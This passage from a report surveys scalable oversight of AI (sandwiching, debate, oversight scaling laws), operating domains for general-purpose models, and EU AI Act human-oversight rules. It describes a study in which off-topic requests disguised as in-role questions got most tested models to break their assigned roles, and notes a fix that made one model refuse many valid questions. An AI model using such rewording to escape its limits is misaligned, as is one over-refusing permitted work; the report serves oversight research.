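Specifying the task doesn't help much if the overseer cannot judge the work. A patient may know exactly what they want from a diagnosis and still be unable to check whether it is correct. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment using "sandwiching". In this approach, researchers choose a task on which a model is better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then judge how well they did. Bowman and colleagues simplified this by using multiple-choice questions with known answers. Some came from specialised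 exams, and others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult.

| Questions | People alone | Model alone (best method) | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised exams | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Stories, with a time limit | 49% | 67% | 77% |

Participants found sensible ways to check the model, such as asking it for a quotation and looking for the passage in the story, or starting a new conversation for each possible answer to see whether the model contradicted itself. The results were encouraging but came from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues excluded two others who did better without help than the model did. They also told participants the right answer after each question, which real overseers rarely have. Even when the participants' combined vote on an exam question showed the highest possible confidence, it was wrong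 19% of the time.

People have less to add to the answers of more recent models. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared over 420 laypeople with GPT-5-mini on questions about knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions and the laypeople's majority vote on 49.9%. Choosing between their answers according to confidence gave 69.3%, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so choosing perfectly between them would have raised accuracy to about 78%. But the model's confidence was a poor guide to when it needed help.

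Xu and colleagues also tried to help people on the questions where the model was least confident. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, so people mostly adopted its correct answers and seldom caught its errors.

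Another method, which divided each question into smaller ones, helped with long texts but not with detecting deception. The model produced questions about the subject of a conversation, such as gardening advice, but none about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. An overseer can therefore have a well-defined list of questions that omits the one needed to detect a problem. These results come from laypeople and one model, and experts might have caught more.

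Debate is a more promising way to help non-experts. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with claims about unfamiliar science and technology, collecting 507 human judgments across its experiments. In the main test, debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not help. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

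These are real improvements from a low starting point. The judges chose between two statements, so guessing would give 50%, and 57.6% is not much better. They began below 50% partly because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the general topic. Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the fall was not statistically significant.

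Success also depends heavily on the task when AI systems oversee stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimated how often such oversight would succeed at a gap of 400 points in general ability, on a rating scale like the one used in chess, where a player with that lead is expected to score about 91% of the points. The estimated success rate was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% in a test involving code with hidden backdoors and 9.4% in a war game.

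Researchers could score all these experiments because they knew the right answers or the rules of the game. It is harder to tell whether a method works outside such settings. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that checking a model's work step by step works well in mathematics, where each step has a verifiable answer, but open-ended work by agents often has no such answers. It describes the evidence as too weak to rank the methods for agents in real use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, as of October, there was no known documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

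## Defining an operating domain for a general-purpose model

A company could declare which tasks a model is for and supervise only those, rather than every task it might perform. Vehicle manufacturers similarly state the roads, speeds and weather they designed a driving feature for. Researchers have tried to write an equivalent statement for general-purpose models, and a few organisations now run products with this kind of boundary.

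### Khlaaf's proposal

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed extending the operational design domain (ODD) to "general multi-modal models" such as Claude and Stable Diffusion. Most audits examine a model's general properties without specifying where it will be used. But each application has its own hazards, and the number of applications has no obvious limit. Khlaaf concludes that the risk of such a model can't be tractably evaluated until its conditions of use are defined.

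Aviation regulators use type certification to approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. They have no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle that might operate anywhere, and Khlaaf argues that it would be equally unproductive to insist on evaluating a model for every conceivable task first. This is a good argument for starting with particular uses, but an aircraft's design also limits how it can be used. A model approved for drafting invoices can still answer a medical question unless something prevents it, so approving one use achieves little without a way to enforce the limit.

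Khlaaf's domain has five categories. The table applies them to a hypothetical government office that uses a general-purpose model to answer the public's questions about benefits.

| Category | What it covers | Example for the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, such as health, law or finance | Government services |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including people whose data trained the model | Claimants, advisers and the staff who write the guidance |
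| Vector | The part of the system through which harm arises or spreads | An out-of-date page in the assistant's search index |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, race and similar attributes | Disabled claimants who need a different form |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose, such as data, money or equipment | Claimants' personal records |

Assessors choose one application, work through combinations of the other categories and record the hazards they find. In one of Khlaaf's examples, developers train a skin-cancer classifier on data that underrepresents some groups, so the classifier may miss cancers in patients who aren't white. The assessors rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, add safeguards, and repeat the rating until the remaining risk is acceptable. A company that uses one model in several fields needs a separate assessment for each intended use, because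 the same risk can have different causes and consequences in each.

The largest gap is the likelihood rating, which Khlaaf explicitly leaves out of scope. Engineers can measure how often a hardware component wears out, but software usually fails because of its design. Likelihood is even harder to estimate for a model, because the model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf's template rates the skin-cancer hazard "2B", meaning critical severity and "probable" frequency, but the paper gives no method for arriving at "probable". Two careful teams could therefore rank the same hazards differently.

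Choosing an application also leaves a lot of work to do. Khlaaf's baseline lists contain 16 kinds of user or agent, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset, which make 2,128 combinations before assessors consider any vectors. Someone has to decide which combinations are relevant to a given product, although most will not be.

The categories help people search for hazards, but they don't determine whether a particular request is inside the domain. They also don't specify how anyone would notice that the system had left the domain or what it should do next, both of which a vehicle's rules must specify.

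### The application domain

In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, a guide from Germany's Fraunhofer institute for intelligent analysis and information systems, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) consider it practically impossible to write an operational design domain for the model itself, because nobody can systematically describe every input users might give it. They add that no set of tests could show that a model "can do everything", and that developers can settle trade-offs, such as accuracy against fairness, only for a known purpose.

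They therefore define the domain for each application, in two parts. The "application domain" specifies which inputs are permitted, and the "target function" specifies what the application should produce from them. For an assistant that troubleshoots internet connections, a request for a cake recipe is outside the domain. The purpose matters as well as the function, because software that recognises people in camera images might switch on a porch light or help to drive a train, and failing to detect a person is far more serious when driving a train.

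Mock and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a language model read about someone flipping a coin and had to say which side ended up on top. The domain was texts with at most two flips. Anyone can count flips, so this boundary is as clear as a speed limit. Few useful language tasks have a similar quantity to count. Mock and colleagues acknowledge that even the target function can be hard to specify, as with writing a correct summary.

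Khlaaf calls for an operating domain for general models but requires a separate assessment for each use, so in practice the proposal sets the boundary around a deployment, as the guide does.

### A moral operating domain

A system can work as its designers intended in a setting where nobody should use it. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes a "moral operational design domain", which covers what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. Its example is a hammer, which can injure a person but ought to be used on nails. The proposal builds on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, under which a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons.

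One of the two cases is a car that can complete a whole trip while its driver supervises. The relevant reasons include avoiding crashes, saving time and giving older people more independence. These can conflict, for example when the fastest route passes a school at closing time.

In the other case, job applicants record video answers, and software infers traits such as creativity from their facial expressions, words and tone of voice. It learned from interviews with current employees and their performance reviews. The employer may want to reduce discrimination and attract more applicants, while applicants may want control over how they present themselves. A purely technical domain might admit any clear recording in a supported language without addressing whether an employer should score people's faces at all.

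Engineers can already enforce some physical limits. Geofencing keeps a drone out of an area, and flight envelope protection blocks pilots' commands that would exceed an aircraft's operating limits. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that moral limits will stay blurred because people disagree about them and they are hard to quantify. They want people, not the AI, to decide when to depart from the limits, and they leave open the option of not using AI in some contexts. The moral domain is therefore useful for deciding whether and why to build a product, but it doesn't define a condition that software can check.

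### Proposals and products since 2025

The most detailed recent proposal, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026), defines an operating domain for agents. The domain covers familiar conditions, such as the agent's physical surroundings, what its sensors can perceive and the time of day, and adds authorisation rules and social norms such as privacy. Inside the domain, an "autonomy envelope" limits which tools the agent may use, how independently it may act and how long it may work before a checkpoint. If conditions deteriorate, the agent loses some of this freedom, hands over to a person or enters a minimal risk condition.

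In the proposal's example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 and bring water where needed. One layer of software checks the plan against the instructions and rules before the robot looks at the building. A second layer checks the actual conditions. It finds Room 15 closed for a clinical procedure and blocks only that visit, and it lets the robot use a dim corridor below a set speed. A third layer monitors the robot's movements. If each layer works 99% of the time, all three work at least 97% of the time, because their failures add up to at most 3%. But nobody yet knows how to reliably estimate that 99% figure, since an agent's steps depend on one another and its surroundings change. The proposal is also only a sketch, and a robot in a corridor has more measurable conditions than an agent that only handles text.

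GOV.UK Chat, an assistant for the British government's website, is an example of a narrower boundary in use. The Government Digital Service released it in its app without publicity in March 2026 to observe real use before the full launch in May (GDS, *GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026). The assistant runs on the same model as Anthropic's general chatbot Claude (*About GOV.UK Chat*, 2025), but its answers come exclusively from guidance on GOV.UK, according to a ministerial answer (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists the developers' six evaluation criteria, which include whether each response strictly follows that guidance and whether the assistant correctly handles questions outside its scope.

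In pilots, GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. The more relevant error for a domain boundary is answering questions outside that scope, which this figure does not measure.

Safety cases for advanced AI are also starting to define the boundaries of the system they cover. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends stating what is inside the system, what belongs to its environment, what is out of scope and how the system may change while the safety claim applies. In its example of a coding agent, the system includes the model, the surrounding software and the agent's permissions. Giving the agent new permissions would therefore change the system that the safety case describes.

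*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, argues that every AI application would benefit from an operational design domain. Its simple example is a model with a single task, finding welding defects in images. But *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions. Engineers who could fully describe what a defective weld looks like, for example, might not need a model to find one.

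### Four ways to draw the boundary

An organisation can define a model's operating domain by subject, user, permitted action or consequence. Each approach leaves different gaps, as the benefits assistant example illustrates.

A subject boundary is the easiest to explain. The assistant might discuss housing benefit but not medicine. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) treats advice beyond a feature's declared scope as a failure even when it is technically correct, since it may still breach professional or legal limits. However, subjects overlap. A question about disability benefit may need a description of an illness, and a list of banned words would block the question. *Taxonomy of Comprehensive Safety for Clinical Agents* (2025) uses finer distinctions, sorting requests to clinical assistants into 21 classes by the user's intent.

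The office could instead limit who uses the assistant, for instance by requiring an account. Software can check a login more reliably than it can identify the topic of a question. But the account holder may be asking for a neighbour whose circumstances are different, and a trained adviser can safely use an answer that would mislead a claimant.

Limits on actions are the easiest to enforce. If the office never connects the assistant to its claims system, no prompt can make the assistant cancel a claim. This limit doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but it also doesn't prevent harm from what the assistant says. Someone who believes a wrong deadline from the assistant can still lose money.

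A boundary based on consequences comes closest to what the office cares about. It might require a person to handle anything that could stop someone's income or endanger their life. But consequences often depend on facts the assistant lacks. "You have a month to appeal" is harmless if the person asking is just curious, but very harmful if their deadline is tomorrow.

The office would do best to combine them, using action limits wherever software can enforce them and consequences to decide when a person should step in. A sample domain statement could read:

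- **Purpose and subject:** The assistant explains housing, disability and unemployment benefits, using only the office's current published guidance.
- **Users:** It serves adults asking for themselves or helping someone else. Staff may not use it to decide claims.
- **Actions:** It may search and explain the guidance, ask questions and transfer a conversation to an adviser. It has no access to claims and cannot submit or change one.
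- **Consequences:** It offers a transfer if a payment has stopped or a deadline is less than seven days away. It starts one immediately if someone may be in danger.
- **Leaving the domain:** It answers any part of the request that it can, explains what it cannot answer and gives a contact who can. It always provides emergency contacts to someone in danger, whether or not an adviser is free.
- **Responsibility:** The head of the advice service reviews a sample of conversations each month and must approve the statement again if the model, guidance or permissions change.

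### A rephrased request

A user asks whether to stop taking antidepressants, and the assistant correctly declines. The user then writes, "For my disability claim, explain whether someone on my dose could stop taking antidepressants." The request now mentions a permitted subject, but the user still wants medical advice. The operating domain statement excludes the answer because the benefits guidance doesn't contain it. Checking the draft answer against the guidance is therefore more reliable than checking the question for permitted words.

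Models have often failed this kind of test. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) instructed models to play 21 narrow roles, such as a bank helper or a medical scheduler. ChatGPT generated 50 valid questions for each role, and three people checked them. The 3,351 off-topic questions came from a collection of exam questions. Another model then disguised these as requests suited to the role, while keeping their content. The table shows some of the English results.

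| Model | Valid questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but the results show that refusing obvious off-topic questions is poor evidence that a model will refuse disguised ones. Even the good scores have limits, because with further rewording Lei and colleagues got GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer a coding question outside their roles. The exam questions were also far from the roles' subjects, whereas a benefits assistant will get many questions about related subjects such as tax or tenancy law.

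One remedy was to add an instruction after the user's message telling the model to disregard the message and return to its original instructions. This raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4.2% to 85.4%, and the model still accepted 98.3% of valid questions. But the same instruction cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of valid questions from 96.7% to 56.6%. Developers would have to test such a fix on the model they use.

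A single lapse can also weaken the boundary for the rest of a conversation. As a human resources assistant, Llama-3.3 normally refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53.0% immediately after it had answered a disguised one. The benefits office could start a new conversation whenever it detects an exit.

### A mixed request and a user in crisis

Another user writes, "My partner has moved out. Will my housing benefit change, and can I change the locks?" The guidance covers the first question, but the second needs legal advice, which is outside the domain. Under the statement, the assistant explains the benefit rules instead of refusing the whole message, and refers the user elsewhere about the locks, much as the robot skips Room 15 and visits the other rooms.

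One part of a question may depend on another. If the benefit depends on whether the partner still has a right to live in the home, the assistant should ask about this or transfer the user instead of guessing. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tests agents on questions beyond their assigned task and similarly calls for them to acknowledge their limits, ask for clarification or stop.

A third user writes, "You stopped my payment, I haven't eaten for two days and I can't see the point of going on." With a strict subject boundary, the assistant could explain payment reviews helpfully and refuse to discuss anything else, which would be a terrible response. Under the statement, possible danger takes priority, so the assistant gives emergency contacts and stays in the conversation until a person joins, as on the crisis helpline. The adviser can deal with the payment afterwards.

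Developers of a medical scheduling agent faced the same problem. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026) requires such agents to avoid giving medical advice without mishandling emergencies. The domain therefore has to include the emergency response, just as a driving feature must be able to stop safely in rain even if its manufacturer excluded rain from its domain.

### Detecting an exit

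The benefits office could check at several points whether the model has left its operating domain. A separate classifier could examine the request before the model answers, another check could compare the draft answer with the guidance, and access controls could block forbidden actions.

Developers can also examine the model's internal activity. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break this activity into features that people can interpret. The method records how the features change from layer to layer as the model processes valid requests, then scores new requests by how far they depart from that pattern. It needs no examples of forbidden requests, which nobody could collect in full.

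A detector may treat a request as unfamiliar even though it is inside the domain, for example when a claimant writes in dialect with many spelling mistakes. It may also treat a polished question about income tax as normal, although that question is outside the domain. The underlying difficulty, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains, is that developers build an AI system from an approximation of its domain, so the system may not adequately cover some conditions inside the domain.

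A second AI model used as the detector may also meet conditions it was not designed for. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes such detectors because each would need its own operational design domain. This standard is strict, and a fallible detector may be better than none, but it should only supplement fixed limits on the first model's actions.

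Driving is a good test of AI detectors because the conditions are visible and people can label them. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) collected 2,320 images, ten for each of 232 driving conditions, including road markings, signs and weather. They asked four vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, to identify the conditions without training them for the task. They measured recall, the share of labelled conditions that a model found.

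Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved a recall of 73%, GPT-4o 72%, Llama 4 Maverick 67% and Molmo-72B 45%. GPT-4o's recall depended heavily on the instructions. It found 40% of the conditions when it received them as one long list, and 73% when Ünal and colleagues divided the work among five "experts", such as one for signs and one for weather, and told each to reason step by step. Asking the model to reconsider its answers lowered recall to 36%.

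A detector that misses 27% of conditions is too unreliable to determine when a car should stop driving itself. Ünal and colleagues judge the models unsuitable as a car's only sensor for these conditions, but useful for checking routes in advance, when people can correct mistakes. The test images mostly showed daytime scenes. Each image was labelled with only one condition, so the test could not measure false alarms.

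A second test, on a public collection of street images with simpler categories, measured false alarms. Gemini found 97.7% of the labelled objects, but 29% of its detections were wrong. GPT-4o found 92.2%, and 18% of its detections were wrong. A false alarm can make a car stop unnecessarily, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

### False alarms among a million requests

False alarms matter even more when requests outside the domain are rare. In a hypothetical case, the benefits assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10,000 (1%) are outside its domain. Its detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of valid requests.

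The detector catches 9,500 out-of-domain requests and misses 500. It also flags 19,800 of the 990,000 valid requests, so about 68% of its 29,300 alarms are false. Patriot's operators faced a similar problem, because almost every aircraft in the sky was friendly. At five minutes per alarm, the office's advisers need about 2,440 hours, including 1,650 on requests the assistant could have answered.

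Catching more out-of-domain requests would barely reduce the share of alarms that are false. At a catch rate of 99%, the detector would miss 100 requests, and two-thirds of its alarms would still be false. Cutting the rate of wrongly flagged valid requests from 2% to 0.5% instead would reduce the false share to about 34%. The catch rate also depends on how people word their requests. If every out-of-domain request were disguised and the detector caught 63.4% of them, as GPT-5 did in Lei and colleagues' test, it would miss 3,660.

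The office can reduce the harm from false alarms by varying its response. If it is unclear whether a question falls within the domain, the system might ask a clarifying question, which takes a user with a valid request a few seconds. If someone may be in danger, the system should transfer the case to an adviser even on weak evidence, because an unnecessary call from an adviser is much less serious than a missed emergency.

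### Whether a narrow domain removes the model's value

Restricting a general-purpose model to benefits questions might seem wasteful, since companies buy such models for their many uses. If the office only wants a narrow product, perhaps it should build a narrow model.

However, a model's broad ability can be useful within a narrow domain. Claimants describe their problems in unpredictable ways, and a model trained on many kinds of text can connect "my hours got cut" with the rules on earnings. Bloomberg's specialised model, BloombergGPT, beat the general-purpose GPT-3 on financial tasks. The more advanced general-purpose GPT-4 then outperformed BloombergGPT on specialised financial tasks, according to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025). This is one example from several years ago, but it shows that specialised training doesn't guarantee better specialised work.

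A narrow product can also be valuable because many people need it. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that some British government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and that the responsible department estimates GOV.UK Chat could handle up to half of the queries. The department promotes the service, and its estimate is a forecast rather than a measured saving.

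The objection is much stronger for a general chat assistant or an agent that takes on whatever its user needs. People use these products for their breadth, and restricting them to a set of subjects narrow enough to supervise would turn them into different products. A company can still limit their actions and plan for serious consequences, but it has to drop most restrictions on subject.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron. It cites the "curse of flexibility", the tendency of software designers to keep adding functions and patches because no physical material limits them, and suggests building simpler systems for many safety-critical uses. Declaring an operating domain only partly addresses this concern, because the general model keeps its abilities outside that domain. If the restrictions fail, the benefits assistant can give detailed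 advice about antidepressants, which a simple program that only looks up benefit rules cannot do. The office therefore has to weigh the general model's better understanding of claimants' questions against its wider range of possible failures. A general model is easier to justify for explaining benefit rules than for stopping someone's payments.

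## EU law on intended purpose and human oversight

The benefits office chose its assistant's limits itself, but the EU's AI Act will require companies to state what certain AI systems are for and to ensure that people can oversee them in that use. The Act covers both general-purpose models and single-purpose systems, so it is the main legal test of whether the same oversight duties can apply to both.

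### Rules for uses and rules for models

The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before general chatbots were widely available. Its proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use, so software for marking exams would face strict rules and a spam filter almost none. The Parliament and the national governments later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament research service's guide *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes this as a shift from earlier drafts that covered only end uses.

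The final AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. If exam-marking software is built on a general-purpose model, the duty to allow human oversight applies to the software but not to the model.

### How the law identifies a system's purpose

Most duties fall on the "provider". The definition reproduced by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, covers anyone who develops or commissions a system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

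Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), evidence of that purpose includes the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. A company that advertises its software as a way to "choose your next hire" can't avoid the recruitment rules by calling it a filing tool in the manual.

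A system's purpose can make it high-risk in two ways. The system may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment of the product. Or the provider may intend it for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement.

The concept of intended purpose comes from EU product safety law. CEELM's *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* observes that the concept does not fit systems such as ChatGPT well. A chatbot's maker can only give examples of what it is for, while a lift's maker can describe its purpose in a sentence.

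An intended purpose, like a vehicle's operational design domain, is the manufacturer's statement of the conditions of use. A level 3 driving feature must detect when it is about to leave its domain, but the Act's article on human oversight doesn't require an AI system to detect that someone is using it for another purpose.

The Act partly addresses uses outside a system's intended purpose. It calls the predictable ones "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and oversight of a high-risk system must aim to reduce their risks as well as those of intended use. For example, the provider of a system for shortlisting job applicants should consider that managers might use its scores to decide whom to dismiss.

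### The five abilities in Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Providers can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Article 14(4) lists five things that the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies these abilities to a system that ranks job applicants.

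| Part of Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | A recruiter knows that the system handles career breaks badly, and notices that everyone with a break is near the bottom |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | The recruiter judges some applications before looking at their ranks |
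| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows whether a score of 80 means that someone meets 80% of the requirements or did better than 80% of applicants |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter can interview the applicant in 200th place |
| (e) | Intervene, or interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | The recruiter can stop the process before any rejection emails go out |

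Nearly all of these abilities depend on a task. A recruiter needs to know how the system treats career breaks, not where it fails at medical diagnosis. Even stopping the system safely depends on what it was doing, as with the payroll agent. Article 14 therefore fits quite closely with the argument that oversight requires a specified task.

Article 14 generally leaves open whether a person must approve each output or only monitor the system. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate.

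The provision on automation bias is the weakest of the five. It requires only that overseers can stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system, so an employer might think a short training course is enough. The operator in the Tempe crash had been told to watch the road but did not keep watching it. A better safeguard would change how the work is done, for instance by hiding the ranking until the recruiter has read a sample of applications.

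Providers do not yet have an agreed way to show that people can oversee a system "effectively". The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical standards written at the Commission's request. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on providers' quality management, and the European Parliament reports that the rest were still in development.

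### What model developers must do

The chapter on general-purpose models contains no counterpart to Article 14. In Teichmann's account, developers must document how they built and tested a model and give companies that build on it information about its capabilities and limits. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

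Teichmann argues that the Act assigns duties to whoever has the relevant control. A model's developer controls the training but can't ensure that a person is supervising when a hospital or a bank uses the model. The deployer controls that setting, so it is responsible for the people who supervise the model there. This explains the division of duties well, but it omits the provider's duty to design a high-risk system so that those people can supervise it.

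The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models uses "oversight" to mean the developer's internal management of risk, not human supervision of a system in use. Under its Commitment 8, developers must allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). They must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. A director with this role might delay a model's release after poor test results, but would never see the ranking that a recruiter gets from the model.

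Under the code, developers of systemic-risk models should also consider how autonomously a model can act and how people will use it in agents. The European Commission explains that an agent usually counts as an AI system with a general-purpose model inside it, so rules on both systems and models can apply. If a company sells an agent for recruitment, Article 14 will apply because of that purpose. The model's ability to use tools would not be enough on its own.

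EU lawmakers therefore placed oversight where the argument from task specificity implies it belongs. They may not have accepted that argument, since they added the model chapter to an existing proposal and had political reasons to leave the older parts alone. The duties in the model chapter still support oversight indirectly. For example, if a developer reports that its model often overlooks information in the middle of long documents, a recruitment company can warn its customers or shorten the documents.

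### The Act's limited reach over vehicles and weapons

Article 14 does not directly apply to self-driving cars. The European Commission gives autonomous vehicles as a possible example of high-risk AI, but the Act leaves products in Section B of its Annex I, including cars and aircraft, mainly to laws specific to those products. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, only a few of the Act's provisions apply to these products, and Article 14 is not among them. The amendment also moved machinery into Section B.

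The laws for these products are supposed to include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act "in due course". For cars, this would bring general AI rules into the existing vehicle approval system, the opposite of the transfer this report asks about. Officials would have to define "human oversight" for a car with no driver, perhaps as a remote operator's power to request a stop.

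The AI Act does not cover military autonomous weapons, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same assistant to an army and to employers, the Act can apply to the employers' use but not to the army's exclusively military use. The Act therefore provides no evidence about whether rules for weapons work, and an army can't cite compliance with Article 14 as proof that its commanders have meaningful control.

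### When someone changes the purpose

A customer may use a system for something its provider never intended. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer or another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last condition explicitly includes general-purpose AI systems.

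The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendment, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing where the new provider needs it. A company that refuses to help can face a fine.

The duty to help doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This seems fair to a company that never wanted to serve the recruitment market, but an employer that ignores the restriction would take on the provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

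Another part of Article 25 may partly fill the gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and assistance the provider needs. An employer might argue that the chatbot's maker is now its supplier. The maker would probably answer that it had prohibited this use and never agreed to supply anything for it. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle how the two provisions interact.

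### The draft guidelines of May 2026

The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe a system's functions and intended use unambiguously. If they intend the system for several contexts, they should describe those contexts so that authorities can tell whether any of them is high-risk.

Paragraph 12 applies when a provider presents a system in its materials as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. The Commission would then treat the intended purpose as including high-risk uses, which makes the system high-risk. This applies particularly when such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable from what the system can do.

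A disclaimer alone is not enough. Suppose a company's terms of service prohibit using its chatbot for hiring decisions, but its website has a video of a manager using the chatbot to compare CVs. Under paragraph 12, the video would outweigh the terms. The company would have to remove the video and state the same restriction clearly in its contracts, instructions and advertising.

DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed assistants have high-risk purposes. The firm notes that many companies advertise their assistants for human resources, legal research and public-sector decisions, all areas the high-risk list touches.

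The presumption seems to go further than the wording of Article 3(12). The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies and has a separate term for foreseeable uses outside that purpose. Paragraph 12 of the guidelines treats some foreseeable uses as intended because the provider failed to exclude them. A company could argue in court that not mentioning recruitment is different from intending that use. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

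The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July. In September, the European Partnership for Democracy expected the final guidelines by the end of the year (*Intentionality Unlocked*, 2026). The European Commission does not appear to have adopted them as of early December, so there are no changes to paragraph 12 to report.

### An employer that ranks applicants with a chatbot

Suppose an employer receives 300 applications for one job. Its staff already use a general chatbot to write emails, and a manager has it rank the applicants and recommend 20 for interview.

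This use is almost certainly high-risk. The draft guidelines ask whether a system "materially influences" a decision about someone, and DLA Piper concludes that tools for filtering, scoring or ranking candidates typically do. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, such as putting CVs into a common format or finding duplicates. But it never exempts systems on the high-risk list that profile people, and judging applicants from their personal details probably counts as profiling. The employer can't avoid the rules by splitting the ranking among several small tools, because authorities would look at their combined effect.

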